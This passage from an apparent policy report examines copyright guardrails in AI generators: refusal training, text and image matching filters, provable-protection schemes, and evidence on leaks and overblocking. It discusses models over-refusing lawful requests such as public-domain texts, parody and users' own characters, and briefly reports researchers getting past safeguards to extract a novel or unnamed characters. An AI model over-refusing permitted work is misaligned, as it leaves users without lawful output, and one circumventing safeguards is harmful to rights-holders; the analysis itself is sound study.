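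Because the model learns a pattern, it can refuse requests in wordings and languages that nobody put on a list. It can also apply the pattern too broadly and refuse, for example, to give the words of a hymn whose copyright has expired. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports that when the company tested its 2025 image generator on difficult prompts, adding the chat model's refusals to the other blocks stopped more forbidden images but also more permitted ones.

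OpenAI has been more explicit about artists than about characters. In 2023 it made DALL·E 3 refuse requests for images in the style of a living artist, and backed the rule with a blocklist of artists' names. It kept the refusal in 2025, calling it "a conservative approach". The rule did not cover studios' styles, but ChatGPT sometimes refused Studio Ghibli requests anyway, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT*. The model may have applied a trained refusal too broadly, although a fault in another layer could look the same to a user.

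The living-artist rule goes beyond copyright law. It also depends on whether the artist is alive, although copyright usually lasts for decades after death. OpenAI illustrated the policy with a "Picasso-inspired cat", and Picasso's paintings are still under copyright in much of the world. OpenAI said it adopted the rule in response to concerns in the creative community, so artists obtained a refusal they probably couldn't have won in court.

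In 2023, OpenAI said only that it rewrote or refused some prompts for characters and could not anticipate "all permutations". Its 2026 system cards contain no further detail. The September card gives separate test results for nine categories of forbidden image, including sexual, violent and political ones, but none for copyrighted characters or artists' styles.

### Matching text

Output matching is done after the model has produced something, so it doesn't rely on predicting the output from the prompt, as prompt checks do. For text, the simplest method is to search the output for sequences of words that also appear in a protected work.

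Take an invented song line of 17 words: "At the end of the day I count the lanterns on the river and whisper every name." A basic filter would work like this:

1. An engineer chooses a match length, n. If n is 6, the first sequence is "at the end of the day", the second is "the end of the day I", and so on. A text of L words has L − n + 1 such sequences, so this line has 12.
2. The software stores them in an index with sequences from other protected texts, ignoring capitals and punctuation.
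3. When the model writes something, the software divides the output in the same way and looks up each sequence.
4. If it finds one in the index, it stops the answer.

The choice of n determines which outputs the filter stops.

| Output | Longest shared run | n = 6 | n = 8 | n = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact line | 17 words | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| The line with "lights" for "lanterns" | 9 words | Stopped | Stopped | Missed |
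| "At the end of the day we count the lights on the river and murmur every name" | 6 words | Stopped | Missed | Missed |
| "At the end of the day the company made a profit" | 6 words | Stopped by mistake | Allowed | Allowed |

The heavier paraphrase and the sentence about profit share the same six words with the song, so no match length can block one without blocking the other. The engineer could set the filter to ignore common phrases or to add up several short matches, and both would help. But a model can always change more words, and replacing a few words doesn't make a copied verse lawful.

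GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, ran an internal trial of its programming assistant, Copilot. GitHub (2021) used overlapping sequences to study 453,780 suggestions that Copilot had made to nearly 300 employees. It counted brackets and punctuation marks as "words" because they carry much of the meaning in code.

The following year GitHub let users block suggestions that matched public code for 150 characters or more, ignoring spaces and line breaks, according to its *Preview* (2022). Copilot now compares each suggestion, together with about 150 characters of the code around it, with an index of all public repositories on GitHub. Depending on the user's settings, it discards a matching suggestion or shows where the matching code came from and under what licence. GitHub says matches typically occur in less than 1% of suggestions. Some Copilot products can't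 block matches and only show the references.

This filter looks for public code, whether or not anyone would object to sharing it. Many programmers publish code under licences that let anyone reuse it. The filter also doesn't cover private repositories or code stored outside GitHub, so it doesn't protect owners whose work never appeared publicly there.

Microsoft sells a separate service that checks the output of language models for protected text and code. Its guide sets different limits for different kinds of work:

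- Lyrics: more than 11 words.
- News articles: more than 200 characters, or roughly 35 words.
- Recipes: 40 characters or more of stories, creative names or creative descriptions. Lists of ingredients and basic instructions are acceptable.
- "Selected web content": more than 200 characters from a single site, the medical publisher WebMD.

The recipe rule follows copyright law fairly closely, since the law protects a cook's anecdotes but not the method. The word limits don't come from the statute, which sets no number of words that anyone may quote. A lower limit for songs makes some sense because 12 words can be a whole chorus. Sag has also pointed out that copying a few notes can infringe a song's copyright, while infringing a literary work's copyright takes much closer copying.

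The guide doesn't explain why WebMD has its own category. Whatever the reason, a matching service protects only the works in its index, and the company that runs the service chooses those works.

An index also goes out of date. GitHub refreshes its index every few months. Microsoft warns that its code index stops at 6 April 2023, so the service can't detect code added to GitHub after that. A developer with a working system could probably add one publisher's catalogue within days of receiving a letter, but only if the publisher supplied the text and the developer treated the request as urgent.

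Google's Gemini can also stop partway through an answer because its output matches existing text. Developers who use Gemini in their own software receive a code for the reason each answer ended. GeminiEx's *Gemini.Types.Enums.FinishReason*, the documentation for an independent tool that connects to Gemini, lists "recitation" separately from codes for safety, blocklists and prohibited content. According to a reply on Google's developer forum, the "recitation" code means the output may resemble text from copyrighted sources in the training data.

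The reply was to Martin_Phee, who wrote in *RECITATION just started out the blue* that Gemini had begun stopping on freely available documents from the US Food and Drug Administration. Gemini had named the source as a patent application, which he wasn't using. In *Encountering the finishReason*, another developer had permission to copy some documents and said so in the prompt, but Gemini still stopped. Word matching alone can't distinguish a licensed copy from an unlicensed one, because both contain the same words.

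### Matching images

Two pictures of Elsa may not have a single pixel in common. Software that compares images therefore usually starts with an encoder, a model that turns each picture into a long list of numbers. Pictures with similar content get similar lists. The software can then compare an output, a, with a reference picture, b, using a score called cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

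The top of the fraction multiplies each number in one list by its counterpart in the other and adds up the results. The bottom adjusts for the size of the numbers. Real lists contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If the reference is (0.6, 0.8) and the output is (0.8, 0.6), the score is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. An output of (1, 0) would score only 0.6. The filter compares the output with every reference picture and blocks it if any score reaches a chosen threshold.

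Suppose a filter gives images these invented scores: 0.95 for a near-copy of a frame from a film, 0.88 for a cartoon mocking Disney, 0.85 for a user's own ice queen, and 0.78 for Elsa seen from behind in a winter coat. A threshold of 0.9 stops only the near-copy. A threshold of 0.8 also stops the satire and the user's own character but misses Elsa. Lowering it to 0.75 would catch Elsa but also stop many more ice queens.

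One ChatGPT user complained in *Image Generation Policy Limits My Creative Freedom* that the system had made this sort of mistake, treating the user's own character as somebody else's and refusing to draw it. The user couldn't tell which check had stopped the request.

A character may also occupy only a small part of a picture, such as a poster on a bedroom wall. OpenAI hasn't described how it handles this for characters, but it faced the same difficulty with sexual images in DALL·E 3. Its classifier often missed pictures that were harmless apart from one area. To address this, OpenAI made extra training examples by pasting sexual images over a fifth of the area of harmless ones.

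On a test set of 64 difficult images, many with small offensive areas, the detection rate rose from 48% to 64%. It reached 78% when the classifier also scanned three sections of each image separately. A developer could use the same technique to detect Elsa on the bedroom wall, but it would then block more images of ordinary bedrooms with a poster.

OpenAI's newer image generators also use a reasoning model to check the prompt, any uploaded pictures and the finished image. This model may recognise Elsa without a stored reference picture and could, in principle, consider whether the image is a parody. OpenAI tested Images 2.0 across all its policies. The prompt check caught 77% of forbidden images, the image check caught 87%, and the two together caught 96%.

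Studios have started buying similar checks for their own work. A startup called CopySight scans AI-generated pictures and videos for faces, logos and other protected material and gives each a "Copy Score" (Cheng, 2026, *Can a Copyright Risk Detector for AI-Created Media Protect Artists and Studios?*). Gemini won't draw the Mandalorian from *Star Wars* by name, so to test CopySight, Cheng used a carefully worded prompt to get Gemini to draw a character close to him.

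If an image or video passes every check, the rights-holder can still ask for its removal. While Sora was available, OpenAI said it honoured such requests from creators, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content*. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) also describes the company's image and audio search tools, which could trace a video back to Sora. These tools helped only after somebody had found the video.

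### Why characters are hard to remove

These measures leave the model able to draw Elsa. A more thorough approach would remove her from the training data, leaving nothing to filter. Developers usually start with deduplication, which removes repeated copies of the same work. This reduces memorisation, in which a model retains training material closely enough to reproduce it, because models are more likely to memorise material that appears many times.

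Deduplication works much better for a painting than for a character. In 2023, Sag tried to get two image generators, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, to copy a Salvador Dalí painting by describing it. He got pictures that looked vaguely like Dalí's work but not like that painting. When he asked for Snoopy on a red doghouse with Christmas lights, both models readily produced the dog. None of the pictures matched any drawing he could find, but he thought they probably infringed anyway.

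Sag calls this the "Snoopy problem". A model may see a thousand pictures labelled "Snoopy", each with a different pose and background. It learns what they have in common, such as the white body, black ears and round nose. US courts protect a character's consistent, distinctive features, so the features the model learns best are the ones the owner can claim.

Removing a few pictures of Snoopy from the training data makes little difference, because the rest still show him. Deduplication software wouldn't recognise most of them as duplicates. To remove them all, a developer would have to find every strip, film still, toy photograph and fan drawing, including those whose labels don't mention Snoopy. The problem also affects some single works. Midjourney could closely imitate Banksy's stencil of a girl reaching for a balloon even when Sag's prompt didn't name the artist, probably because the training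 data contained many slightly different versions of a simple image.

Sag suggested changing the labels instead. If the training data described Snoopy as "a black-and-white cartoon dog", the model would learn about cartoon dogs in general from those pictures, and prompting it with his name would no longer produce him. As an alternative, Sag proposed blocking prompts that use a character's name by itself while allowing prompts that combine it with other elements, to leave room for parody. That would restrict satirists less than an ordinary blocklist, but anyone who wanted a plain picture of Snoopy could get around it by adding a second element.

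Relabelling helps only with models that the developer hasn't trained yet. To change an existing model, a developer can try unlearning, which adjusts the weights so that the model behaves as if it had never seen the work. This is faster than training a new model from scratch. But the features a model uses to draw Snoopy also help it draw other cartoon dogs, so removing him thoroughly could make those drawings worse. A gentler change might still let users generate him by describing him well.

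These difficulties help explain why demands usually lead to filters first. In 2025, eWeek's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character* suggested that OpenAI may have found it easier to block named characters in Sora than to remove them from the training data afterwards.

### Near access-freeness

Filters offer no proof that a model won't copy. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) tried to provide such a proof in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*. They started from the US rule that a copyright owner must show both that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are similar. If two poets who have never heard of each other write the same poem, neither has infringed. The paper therefore compares a model with a hypothetical "safe" one that has never seen the protected work.

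Their condition, near access-freeness, requires that for every protected work C and every prompt x,

Δ( p(· | x) ‖ safe_C(· | x) ) ≤ k

- p(· | x) is the real model's output distribution, meaning the probability it gives to each possible answer to the prompt.
- safe_C(· | x) is the same for a model trained without access to C.
- Δ measures how far apart the two distributions are.
- k is the largest difference allowed, in bits.

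In the strictest version, Δ is the largest value of log₂[p(y | x) / safe_C(y | x)] over every answer y that the real model might give. No answer can then be more than 2ᵏ times as likely from the real model as from the safe one. The same limit applies to any group of answers, including V_C, all those substantially similar to the protected work:

p(V_C | x) ≤ 2ᵏ × safe_C(V_C | x)

Suppose a model that has never seen the song about lanterns has a one-in-a-trillion chance of writing it. If k is 10, the real model's chance is at most 1,024 times higher, or about one in a billion. If k is 40, the multiplier is more than a trillion, so the formula would allow the model to copy the song every time.

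Training a separate model without each protected work would be far too expensive, so Vyas and colleagues split the training data in two, put each protected work in only one half, and trained a model on each half. Their simplest method gives every possible answer the lower of the two models' probabilities, then scales the results up so that they add to one. If one model has memorised a protected song but the other has almost no chance of writing it, the combined model will usually have almost no chance either.

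The strength of the guarantee depends on how much the two models' distributions overlap. If they overlap by half, scaling up doubles every probability and k is 1. With less overlap, k is larger and the guarantee is weaker.

The researchers acknowledged that the condition allows copying when a user pastes in a song and asks the model to repeat it, because even the safe model will copy it. They compared this to pasting text into a word processor. They also left open what value of k would be acceptable, since a short poem contains far less information than a picture.

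### Why the guarantee falls short

Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proved that a model can satisfy near access-freeness and still let users copy its training data word for word. The condition limits what each answer reveals, but a user can ask many questions. Cohen constructed a model that leaks little enough training data in each answer to meet the limit, however small the limit is, but a user who asks enough questions can reconstruct the whole dataset.

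A single prompt can also be enough if k varies from prompt to prompt, as it does in the simplest method. Cohen imagined a model that stores each work under a description of its ideas, which anyone may lawfully write. Asked for rhyming advice about facing fear and making one's way in life, it could return the full text of the Dr. Seuss book *Oh, the Places You'll Go!*

Suppose the model trained on the half containing the book always answers that prompt with the book, while the model trained on the other half has a one-in-a-trillion chance of doing so. For each possible answer, the method takes the lower of the two probabilities, which is one in a trillion for the book and zero for everything else. It then scales these up to add to one, so the combined model returns the book every time. Its k for that prompt is about 40, so the guarantee's formula still holds but no longer rules anything out.

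Cohen designed these models to fail, and acknowledges that the method may still give useful protection in many ordinary settings. Li, Shen and Kawaguchi attacked the method experimentally by repeatedly prompting a protected model until it produced infringing images, though Cohen notes that their version of the algorithm differed from the original.

The legal objection would remain even if nobody could trick the model. As Cohen reports, Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that defendants who copied a work can't escape liability by showing that they would have copied it from somewhere else. A model trained on no official *Peanuts* strips might still draw Snoopy if it was trained on unlicensed fan art. If the developer treated that model as "safe", the real model could match it closely and still copy the character. A stricter definition of "safe" would exclude the fan art too, but then the developer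 would have to find all of it.

This objection rules out near access-freeness as a legal defence. It matters less for engineering, because a developer could still use the condition to make copying rarer. The bigger obstacle for developers is splitting the data properly. Every picture of Snoopy has to go in the same half, and researchers doubt that anyone can sort the enormous datasets behind general-purpose models that thoroughly.

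Cohen proposed a different guarantee, modelled on the "clean rooms" in which engineers build a compatible product from a description without seeing the original. It protects users who don't set out to copy. If a user would almost never copy protected works when using a model trained without them, they should also be very unlikely to copy them with the real model. The guarantee covers any number of prompts, so it closes the gap that Cohen found in near access-freeness.

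He proved that a developer can provide this guarantee with differential privacy, a training method that uses random noise to limit the influence of any one item. But the proof applies only if the training data contains at most one item derived from each copyrighted work. A dataset could include the cover of the Beatles' *Abbey Road* or a parody of it, but not both, and it could probably include only one picture of Snoopy.

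## What do the filters miss, and what lawful uses do they block?

A copyright filter can leak, letting through an output that infringes, or overblock, stopping something the law allows. Testers have mostly studied leaks, which are easier to document because anyone can save a leaked picture of Elsa, count it and show it to a judge. When a filter refuses a parody, the only record is an error message.

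### VN.ai's test of 15 models

VN.ai, a startup that checks generative models for copyright infringement, tested 15 popular models for its first quarterly report, which Deadline covered in October 2026. Midjourney v8.1 reproduced studios' characters most often, according to *Midjourney возглавила антирейтинг нейросетей по нарушению авторских прав голливудских студий*, a summary on the Russian film site Фильм Про. All 15 models, including Google's Nano Banana and ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, produced a protected character at least once from a prompt that didn't name it.

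With enough attempts, a tester would get almost any model to leak "at least once", even a careful one. If a model leaks an unnamed character in 1% of attempts, the chance of at least one leak in n attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% for 100 attempts and 95% for 300. The result shows that no company has a leakproof filter, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary user would see a leak.

VN.ai also scored "brand safety", or keeping characters out of scenes that could damage the owner's reputation, such as violence or drug use. Midjourney failed on 37% of text prompts. MiniMax H3 failed 55% of the time when it made a video from an image the tester supplied.

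Brand safety is an owner's standard, not a legal one. A cartoon of Mickey Mouse taking drugs fails even if it is a lawful parody, while a wholesome near-copy of a film frame passes, although it is more likely to infringe. So the 37% figure doesn't mean that 37% of Midjourney's outputs break the law. The figure also depends heavily on the prompts, since a tester who keeps asking for drugs and violence will record more failures than one who uses ordinary users' prompts. Фильм Про doesn't give the number of prompts or explain how VN.ai chose them.

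VN.ai sells leak detection, so it benefits when leaks look common. Its parent company, ARCOS Labs (2026), said in a press release that VN.ai had delivered "forensic reports" to studios and talent agencies and was exploring trials with major studios. This commercial interest doesn't make its findings wrong, but VN.ai has little reason to count the lawful requests that models refuse. A model that refused every prompt would get a perfect score on both of its measures.

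The press release also traces the company's origin to the Studio Ghibli images of March 2025. Those images mostly imitated a style, so the company may think more needs protecting than the law covers.

Nelson Chu, who founded the company, thinks developers tolerate leaks because famous characters attract paying users. He expects the holdouts to tighten their rules once other developers do.

### Seedance before and after the letters

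At the end of March 2026, as ByteDance's video generator Seedance 2.0 was reaching users outside China, The Next Web (2026) reported that careful wording could still get "likeness-adjacent" characters past the model's filters. These characters evoke a real person or a protected character without quite matching. The article credited unnamed "industry observers" and gave no failure rate.

The next version seems to have done better. In August, a study found that Seedance 2.5 blocked attempts to use the studios' property, according to PlayGround.ru's *Seedance 2.5 начал блокировать создание дипфейков Круза и Питта*, whose headline refers to deepfakes of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt. The site's summary doesn't name the tester. TechNode reported that the Motion Picture Association praised ByteDance's new guardrails that same month, but the association had just signed an agreement with the company.

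VN.ai's October report also found that Seedance had improved noticeably since the studios' letters, but version 2.5 still produced at least one character that the tester hadn't named. A filter that recognises the name "Tom Cruise" may still miss a description of a character.

There is much less evidence about what Seedance blocks by mistake. In March, paying users in China complained that the new filters were rejecting even harmless prompts much more often, according to The Decoder's *Hollywood copyright complaints force Bytedance to shelve global launch*, which cites The Information. The timing is consistent with a stricter filter, but nobody published a rejection rate, and the users decided for themselves which prompts were harmless.

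### Characters that nobody named

Researchers had found the same weakness in older image generators. In *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, He, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested models on 50 popular characters from 18 studios. They scored each output on whether it showed the character and, separately, on whether it still matched the user's request. Without the second score, a filter could rate well by returning useless images.

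Researchers found that a few generic words could be enough to make an image model produce a famous character. Rewriting the prompt, as DALL·E 3 did, did not prevent this by itself. It worked better when the system also gave the model a list of features to avoid.

*How to Evaluate and Mitigate IP Infringement in Visual Generative AI?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports similar leaks in DALL·E 3, Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Video Diffusion and Sora. The models produced close likenesses of characters owned by Sony, Marvel and Nintendo, sometimes from a description alone. Sony's AI laboratory took part in the research.

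Companies have since replaced most of these models, so the old failure rates are weak evidence of how often the new ones fail. But VN.ai's results suggest that the weakness persisted into late 2026.

Some of these leaks also harm the user, so filtering them out can protect users too. Someone who asks for a generic cartoon hero for a shop sign and unknowingly gets a studio's character could receive a cease-and-desist letter.

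### Copied text

Researchers can test a text model's guardrails for both leaks and overblocking by asking it for passages from copyrighted and public-domain books. Guardrails that work well would stop the model from reciting a current bestseller but let it recite Jane Austen.

Mueller, Görge and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *LLMs and Memorization*. They prompted chat models as an ordinary user might and looked for copied passages of at least 160 characters, a threshold they borrowed from a German law on upload filters. They also recorded whether the model refused or made up a passage instead. The models differed greatly in how much protected text they reproduced and in how well they distinguished it from text that anyone may copy.

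GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were among the best performers, as were two less capable models, Alpaca and Luminous. A model can avoid copying because it has a good guardrail or because it has memorized very little, so a low number of copied passages doesn't prove that the guardrail works. The public-domain books help separate these explanations. A model that can recite Austen but not the bestseller probably has a guardrail, although Austen may also have appeared more often in its training data.

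In the same year, Liu, Sun and colleagues published *SHIELD*, a benchmark with a third category for works that are protected in some countries but not in others. The US copyright on Agatha Christie's *The Murder at the Vicarage*, for example, expired at the start of 2026, but the novel stays in copyright in Britain until the end of 2046. An answer that reproduces its text could therefore be lawful for a reader in the US but infringing for one in Britain.

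Liu and colleagues found that the models often produced protected text, and produced much more when someone deliberately tried to get around the safeguards. They also warned that models could restrict texts that nobody owns. Their proposed defence looks up a work's copyright status online instead of relying on the model. This should reduce mistakes about old books, but no register can show whether a particular quotation is fair use.

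*Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of a book a determined user could extract from four commercial models, using works including the first *Harry Potter* novel.

| Model | Share of the novel recovered nearly word for word | Did the researchers have to defeat a safeguard first? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
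| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes, and the model later refused to continue |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the percentages can't be used to rank the models fairly. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have released stronger ones since. Few customers would work that hard to get a novel they could borrow from a library. But the results show that a guardrail can stop nearly every casual request and still fail against someone persistent. To judge the claim by Anthropic's expert that its current lyrics guardrails are "extremely effective", readers therefore need to know who was trying to get the lyrics and how hard they tried.

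### Why most blocks can be mistakes

Even an accurate filter can block more lawful requests than infringing ones if few people ask for infringing material. Suppose, with invented figures, that users send a model 1,000,000 prompts and 1% of them are requests for infringing output. A filter that catches 95% of those and wrongly stops 2% of the rest would block 9,500 infringing requests and 19,800 lawful ones.

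| | Infringing requests | Lawful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Blocked | 9,500 | 19,800 |
| Allowed | 500 | 970,200 |

The filter blocks 29,300 requests, and 19,800 of them, or about two thirds, are lawful. In general,

share of blocks that are mistaken = f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + cb]

where b is the share of requests that seek infringing output, c is the share of those that the filter catches, and f is the share of lawful requests that it wrongly stops.

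Catching more infringement hardly changes the share of blocks that are mistaken. If c rises from 95% to 99%, the share is still two thirds. If f falls from 2% to 0.5%, it drops to about one third. The share also depends on how many requests seek infringing output. If 10% do, as might happen on an app where people mostly want to play with famous characters, only about 16% of the original filter's blocks are mistaken.

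A filter can still be worth using when a high share of its blocks are mistaken. In the example, 98% of lawful requests still go through, and a user who gets a wrong refusal may reword the prompt. An owner could reasonably argue that 9,500 near-copies do more harm than 19,800 minor annoyances, though that depends on what the annoyed users were trying to make.

The overall error rate can also hide who bears the errors. Suppose 10,000 of the million prompts mention a particular character. Of those, 8,000 seek infringing copies and 2,000 are for reviews, parodies and other lawful uses. No other prompt is infringing. A block on the character's name would stop all 10,000, including every lawful request about that character. Those 2,000 mistakes would be only a fifth of the blocks and 0.2% of the lawful requests on the whole service.

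### Which lawful uses are at risk?

Parody is the hardest case because it has to remind the audience of its target. The better it does this, the more it resembles the material a filter is built to detect. In *Campbell*, the Supreme Court accepted that a parodist needs to borrow from the original, but gave less latitude to satire that borrows a famous work to mock something else. A parody of SpongeBob therefore has a better claim to fair use than a joke that uses him to mock income tax, and a filter would have to identify the target of the joke to tell them apart.

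Critics and teachers often need a work's exact words. A reviewer might quote a chorus to explain why it is bad, but Microsoft's matching service can flag lyrics longer than 11 words. The US statute lists criticism and teaching among the purposes that can qualify as fair use, though neither is enough on its own. A teacher who wants two verses for a class to compare might type nearly the same request as one who wants to avoid buying a workbook, but only the first has a good case for fair use.

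Public-domain works should be much easier to handle, since anyone may copy them for any reason. A filter can still wrongly block an old song that shares its title with a newer one, or an old text if its index contains a modern edition. Characters are harder to filter correctly. Anyone in the United States may draw the Mickey Mouse of *Steamboat Willie*, but later films added features that are still under copyright, so a filter has to distinguish between versions of the character.

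Many European countries allow some copying for personal use, but the United States has no general exception for it. The Supreme Court did hold in 1984 that people could record television programmes at home to watch later. A parent who wants Elsa on one birthday card might have a fair-use argument, but not an especially safe one.

Seedance's ban on real faces blocks fake videos of Tom Cruise, but it also stops people from animating a photograph of their own grandmother for private use. ByteDance offers the model through CapCut, which has 736 million monthly mobile users, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*. Only some of them can use Seedance, but even a small error rate could affect many people.

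A use that is lawful for the user may not be lawful for the company that helps. In 1996, a federal appeals court ruled against a Michigan copy shop that sold packs of course readings without the publishers' permission. The shop argued that students could have made the copies themselves under fair use, but the court focused on the shop's own commercial copying. A court could apply the same reasoning to a developer that charges for its model.

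Some refusals that look like overblocking to users may therefore be sensible caution by the developer. This defence is strongest for private copies and course materials. It is weaker for parody, since publishers and broadcasters have long sold parodies, and it doesn't work for public domain works.

### What evidence is there of overblocking?

Nobody appears to have published figures on how often the copyright guardrails in any current commercial image, video or music generator block lawful requests. The two 2024 text studies compared protected and public-domain works, but they used models that are now obsolete and didn't measure how often a model refuses a lawful parody or review. In OpenAI's 2025 test, extra refusals blocked more permitted images, but the test didn't separate copyright from OpenAI's other content rules.

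*Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives some indirect evidence from a laboratory test of image checkers. The researchers assembled pictures of protected characters and lookalikes that raised no copyright concern, then asked leading vision-language models, which can answer questions about a picture, to tell them apart. The models wrongly classed some of the lookalikes as infringing. Newer models are probably better at this, but the experiment shows why a filter meant for Elsa can also block a user's original ice queen.

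Takedown notices are a larger precedent. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) drew a random sample of 1,826 requests from more than 108 million that rights-holders and their agents had sent over six months. Automated systems had generated most of the requests, and nearly all were for Google to remove links from its search results.

In about 4% of the sample, the material didn't match the work that the sender said it was protecting. Across the full set, that would come to roughly 4.5 million requests. About 28% of the sample raised clear questions about validity, including possible fair use and notices that didn't properly identify the work or the material. Google helped pay for the research and had an interest in showing that notices were unreliable. A questionable notice may still be correct, so 28% is not an error rate. The 4% figure is more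 reliable because identifying a mismatch doesn't require a close legal judgment.

These percentages don't carry over directly to AI models. Takedown requests target files that a person or program has already flagged as suspicious, so a large share of those files should be infringing. A prompt filter screens everyone, and as the example with a million prompts shows, the same error rate means a much larger share of blocks are mistaken when most of the people screened have done nothing wrong.

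False claims of ownership are another source of error. In November 2026, 404 Media reported that a company founded the year before had claimed the copyright in a musician's five-year-old recording. The story ran on the same day as Koebler's *AI-Powered Copyright Hell* (2026). The musician complained of being unable to reach a human. The dispute did not involve a model's guardrails, but a matching filter would enforce a false claim on its list of protected works just as it enforces a valid one.

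Measuring overblocking wouldn't be very difficult. Researchers could collect 1,000 requests that copyright lawyers agree are lawful, including parodies, short quotations and old books, and submit them to each model. If a model refused 2% of them, the margin of error would be about 0.9 percentage points. The researchers would also need to submit matching requests with no famous work in them, to rule out refusals for other reasons, such as violence.

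Developers could answer this question better, because they have records of the prompts people actually send. But they have less reason to publish the results, because a high leak rate helps plaintiffs and a high overblocking rate annoys customers.

### Can users make these works some other way?

Rights-holders can answer that a refusal doesn't silence anyone. A satirist can draw Mickey Mouse by hand, edit a still from a film, or hire an illustrator. People wrote parodies and film reviews long before image generators existed. A private company is also free to decide what its product will make, just as a print shop can turn down a job.

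This is a good answer to anyone who calls a refusal censorship, but it doesn't show that the refusal is harmless. Image generators are most useful to people who can't draw and can't afford an illustrator. If Gemini refuses a parody, a teenager with a good joke may have no other practical way to make it, whereas a professional cartoonist loses little.

The argument that satirists can use other tools also weakens the case for the filter. If those tools are good enough for satirists, they are good enough for people who want counterfeit T-shirts, so the filter protects the owner less than it seems to. Owners would reply that most casual infringers won't bother to switch tools. That is probably true, but most casual parodists won't either, so the filter still prevents some lawful parody.

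The rights-holders' other point, that they can't police outputs one by one, is more persuasive. A popular generator can make millions of images a day, and many stay on users' devices, where rights-holders will never see them. Only the developer can act before an image is made.

That is a strong reason to block near-exact copies at the source, but it does little to justify blocking everything that mentions a character, because owners can still send takedown notices for the doubtful images that people publish. Images that people keep private are hard to police but do the owner very little harm.

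## Whose interests does this arrangement protect?

Owners of famous works who can afford to sue have gained the most. When Disney complained about Gemini's pictures of Elsa, Google blocked them. An illustrator whose drawings helped train an image model also owns copyrights, but she has little chance of getting a similar block. People who only use the model have no part in the talks between rights-holders and AI companies.

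### Studios and record labels

Studios mainly gain control over what models produce. Record labels have also gained money and a say in how developers build models. In September 2026, Suno launched the licensed models it had built with Warner, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters set to* (2026). Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, told staff that licensing was the company's "most effective lever" for protecting its artists.

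The owners' costs are mostly legal. Universal and Sony had still not settled with Suno in September 2026. Filters also fail sometimes, so a studio that gets a block has to keep checking that it works.

### Why studios act and illustrators usually don't

People who share an interest often fail to act on it. The best-known explanation is in the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson studied collective goods, which benefit everyone in a group whether or not they helped to pay. A court ruling that AI training requires a licence would be a collective good for copyright owners, so each owner would prefer somebody else to pay for the lawsuit.

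An owner who expects no help will sue only if

p × s × V > C

where p is the chance of winning, V is what a win would be worth to the whole group, s is this owner's share of V, and C is the cost of the suit.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a ruling would be worth $1 billion each to film studios and to illustrators, and that a suit costs $20 million. A studio with a tenth of its group's gain would get $100 million from a win, so it should sue even if its chance of winning is only one in four. If 100,000 illustrators share their gain equally, each would get $10,000, so none of them would pay for the suit, even though together they have as much at stake as the studios.

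Olson gave three reasons why larger groups do worse. Each member gets a smaller share of the benefit, a few members are less likely to gain enough to pay for everyone, and organising costs more. He called a group "privileged" if at least one member would gain enough to pay the whole cost alone, as the studio in the example would. A "latent" group is so large that nobody notices whether any one member contributes. Illustrators and users both fit that description.

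Medium-sized groups can succeed if they coordinate. The three major record companies coordinated their suits against Suno and Udio through their trade association, and Axios concluded that labels have particular leverage over AI startups when they act together.

Olson's theory needs some adjustment here because a filter often isn't a collective good. Google blocked images of Elsa but still generated images of Shrek, so Disney kept most of the benefit of its letter. A studio that can get its own characters blocked doesn't have to worry about other owners benefiting for free, and those owners gain little from its efforts.

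The theory also does little to explain who wins when Disney confronts Google, since both are large and well organised. It is better at explaining why illustrators and users are missing from the negotiations.

### What it costs to protect a small catalogue

An owner has to find out what models are doing before demanding that they stop. An illustrator with 40 characters who tried five prompts per character on each of the 15 models in VN.ai's test would have 3,000 outputs to check. The illustrator would have to start again when developers released new versions.

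Even large labels can't see from the outside what a developer has copied, and a musician who can't afford to sue never gets access to the developer's records. The labels' original complaint against Suno listed 560 recordings. After they obtained Suno's records through the lawsuit, they said it had used "millions" and asked to add 61,026 works, according to the American Federation of Musicians' *First Amended Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2026). At the maximum statutory award, damages for that many works would total $9.2 billion.

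Free tools have made this a little easier. Alex Reisner, a journalist at The Atlantic, built a search tool that lets musicians look for their songs in AI training datasets, and several, including the singer SZA, have found their work there, according to NPR's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026). But finding a song in a dataset doesn't show that any model reproduces it.

US registration rules widen the gap. An owner who registers too late usually can't recover statutory damages or legal fees from the other side. In 2025 the Copyright Office charged at least $45 to register a single work online, so an illustrator who registered 300 drawings one by one would have paid at least $13,500. Group registration is much cheaper for some kinds of work, such as photographs, but creators have to know about it before anyone copies their work.

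If the illustrator did not register her work in time, she can claim only her actual losses and the infringer's profits from the copying. For one drawing among millions in a dataset, that might be less than a lawyer charges for an hour. A US small-claims tribunal for copyright can award up to $30,000, but a defendant can refuse to take part.

The *Bartz* settlement shows how the registration rule limits who gets paid. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, but the settlement paid for only a small fraction of that number. Many of the copies were duplicates, but the settlement also excluded every book whose owner hadn't registered it in time.

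### Sora's opt-out form

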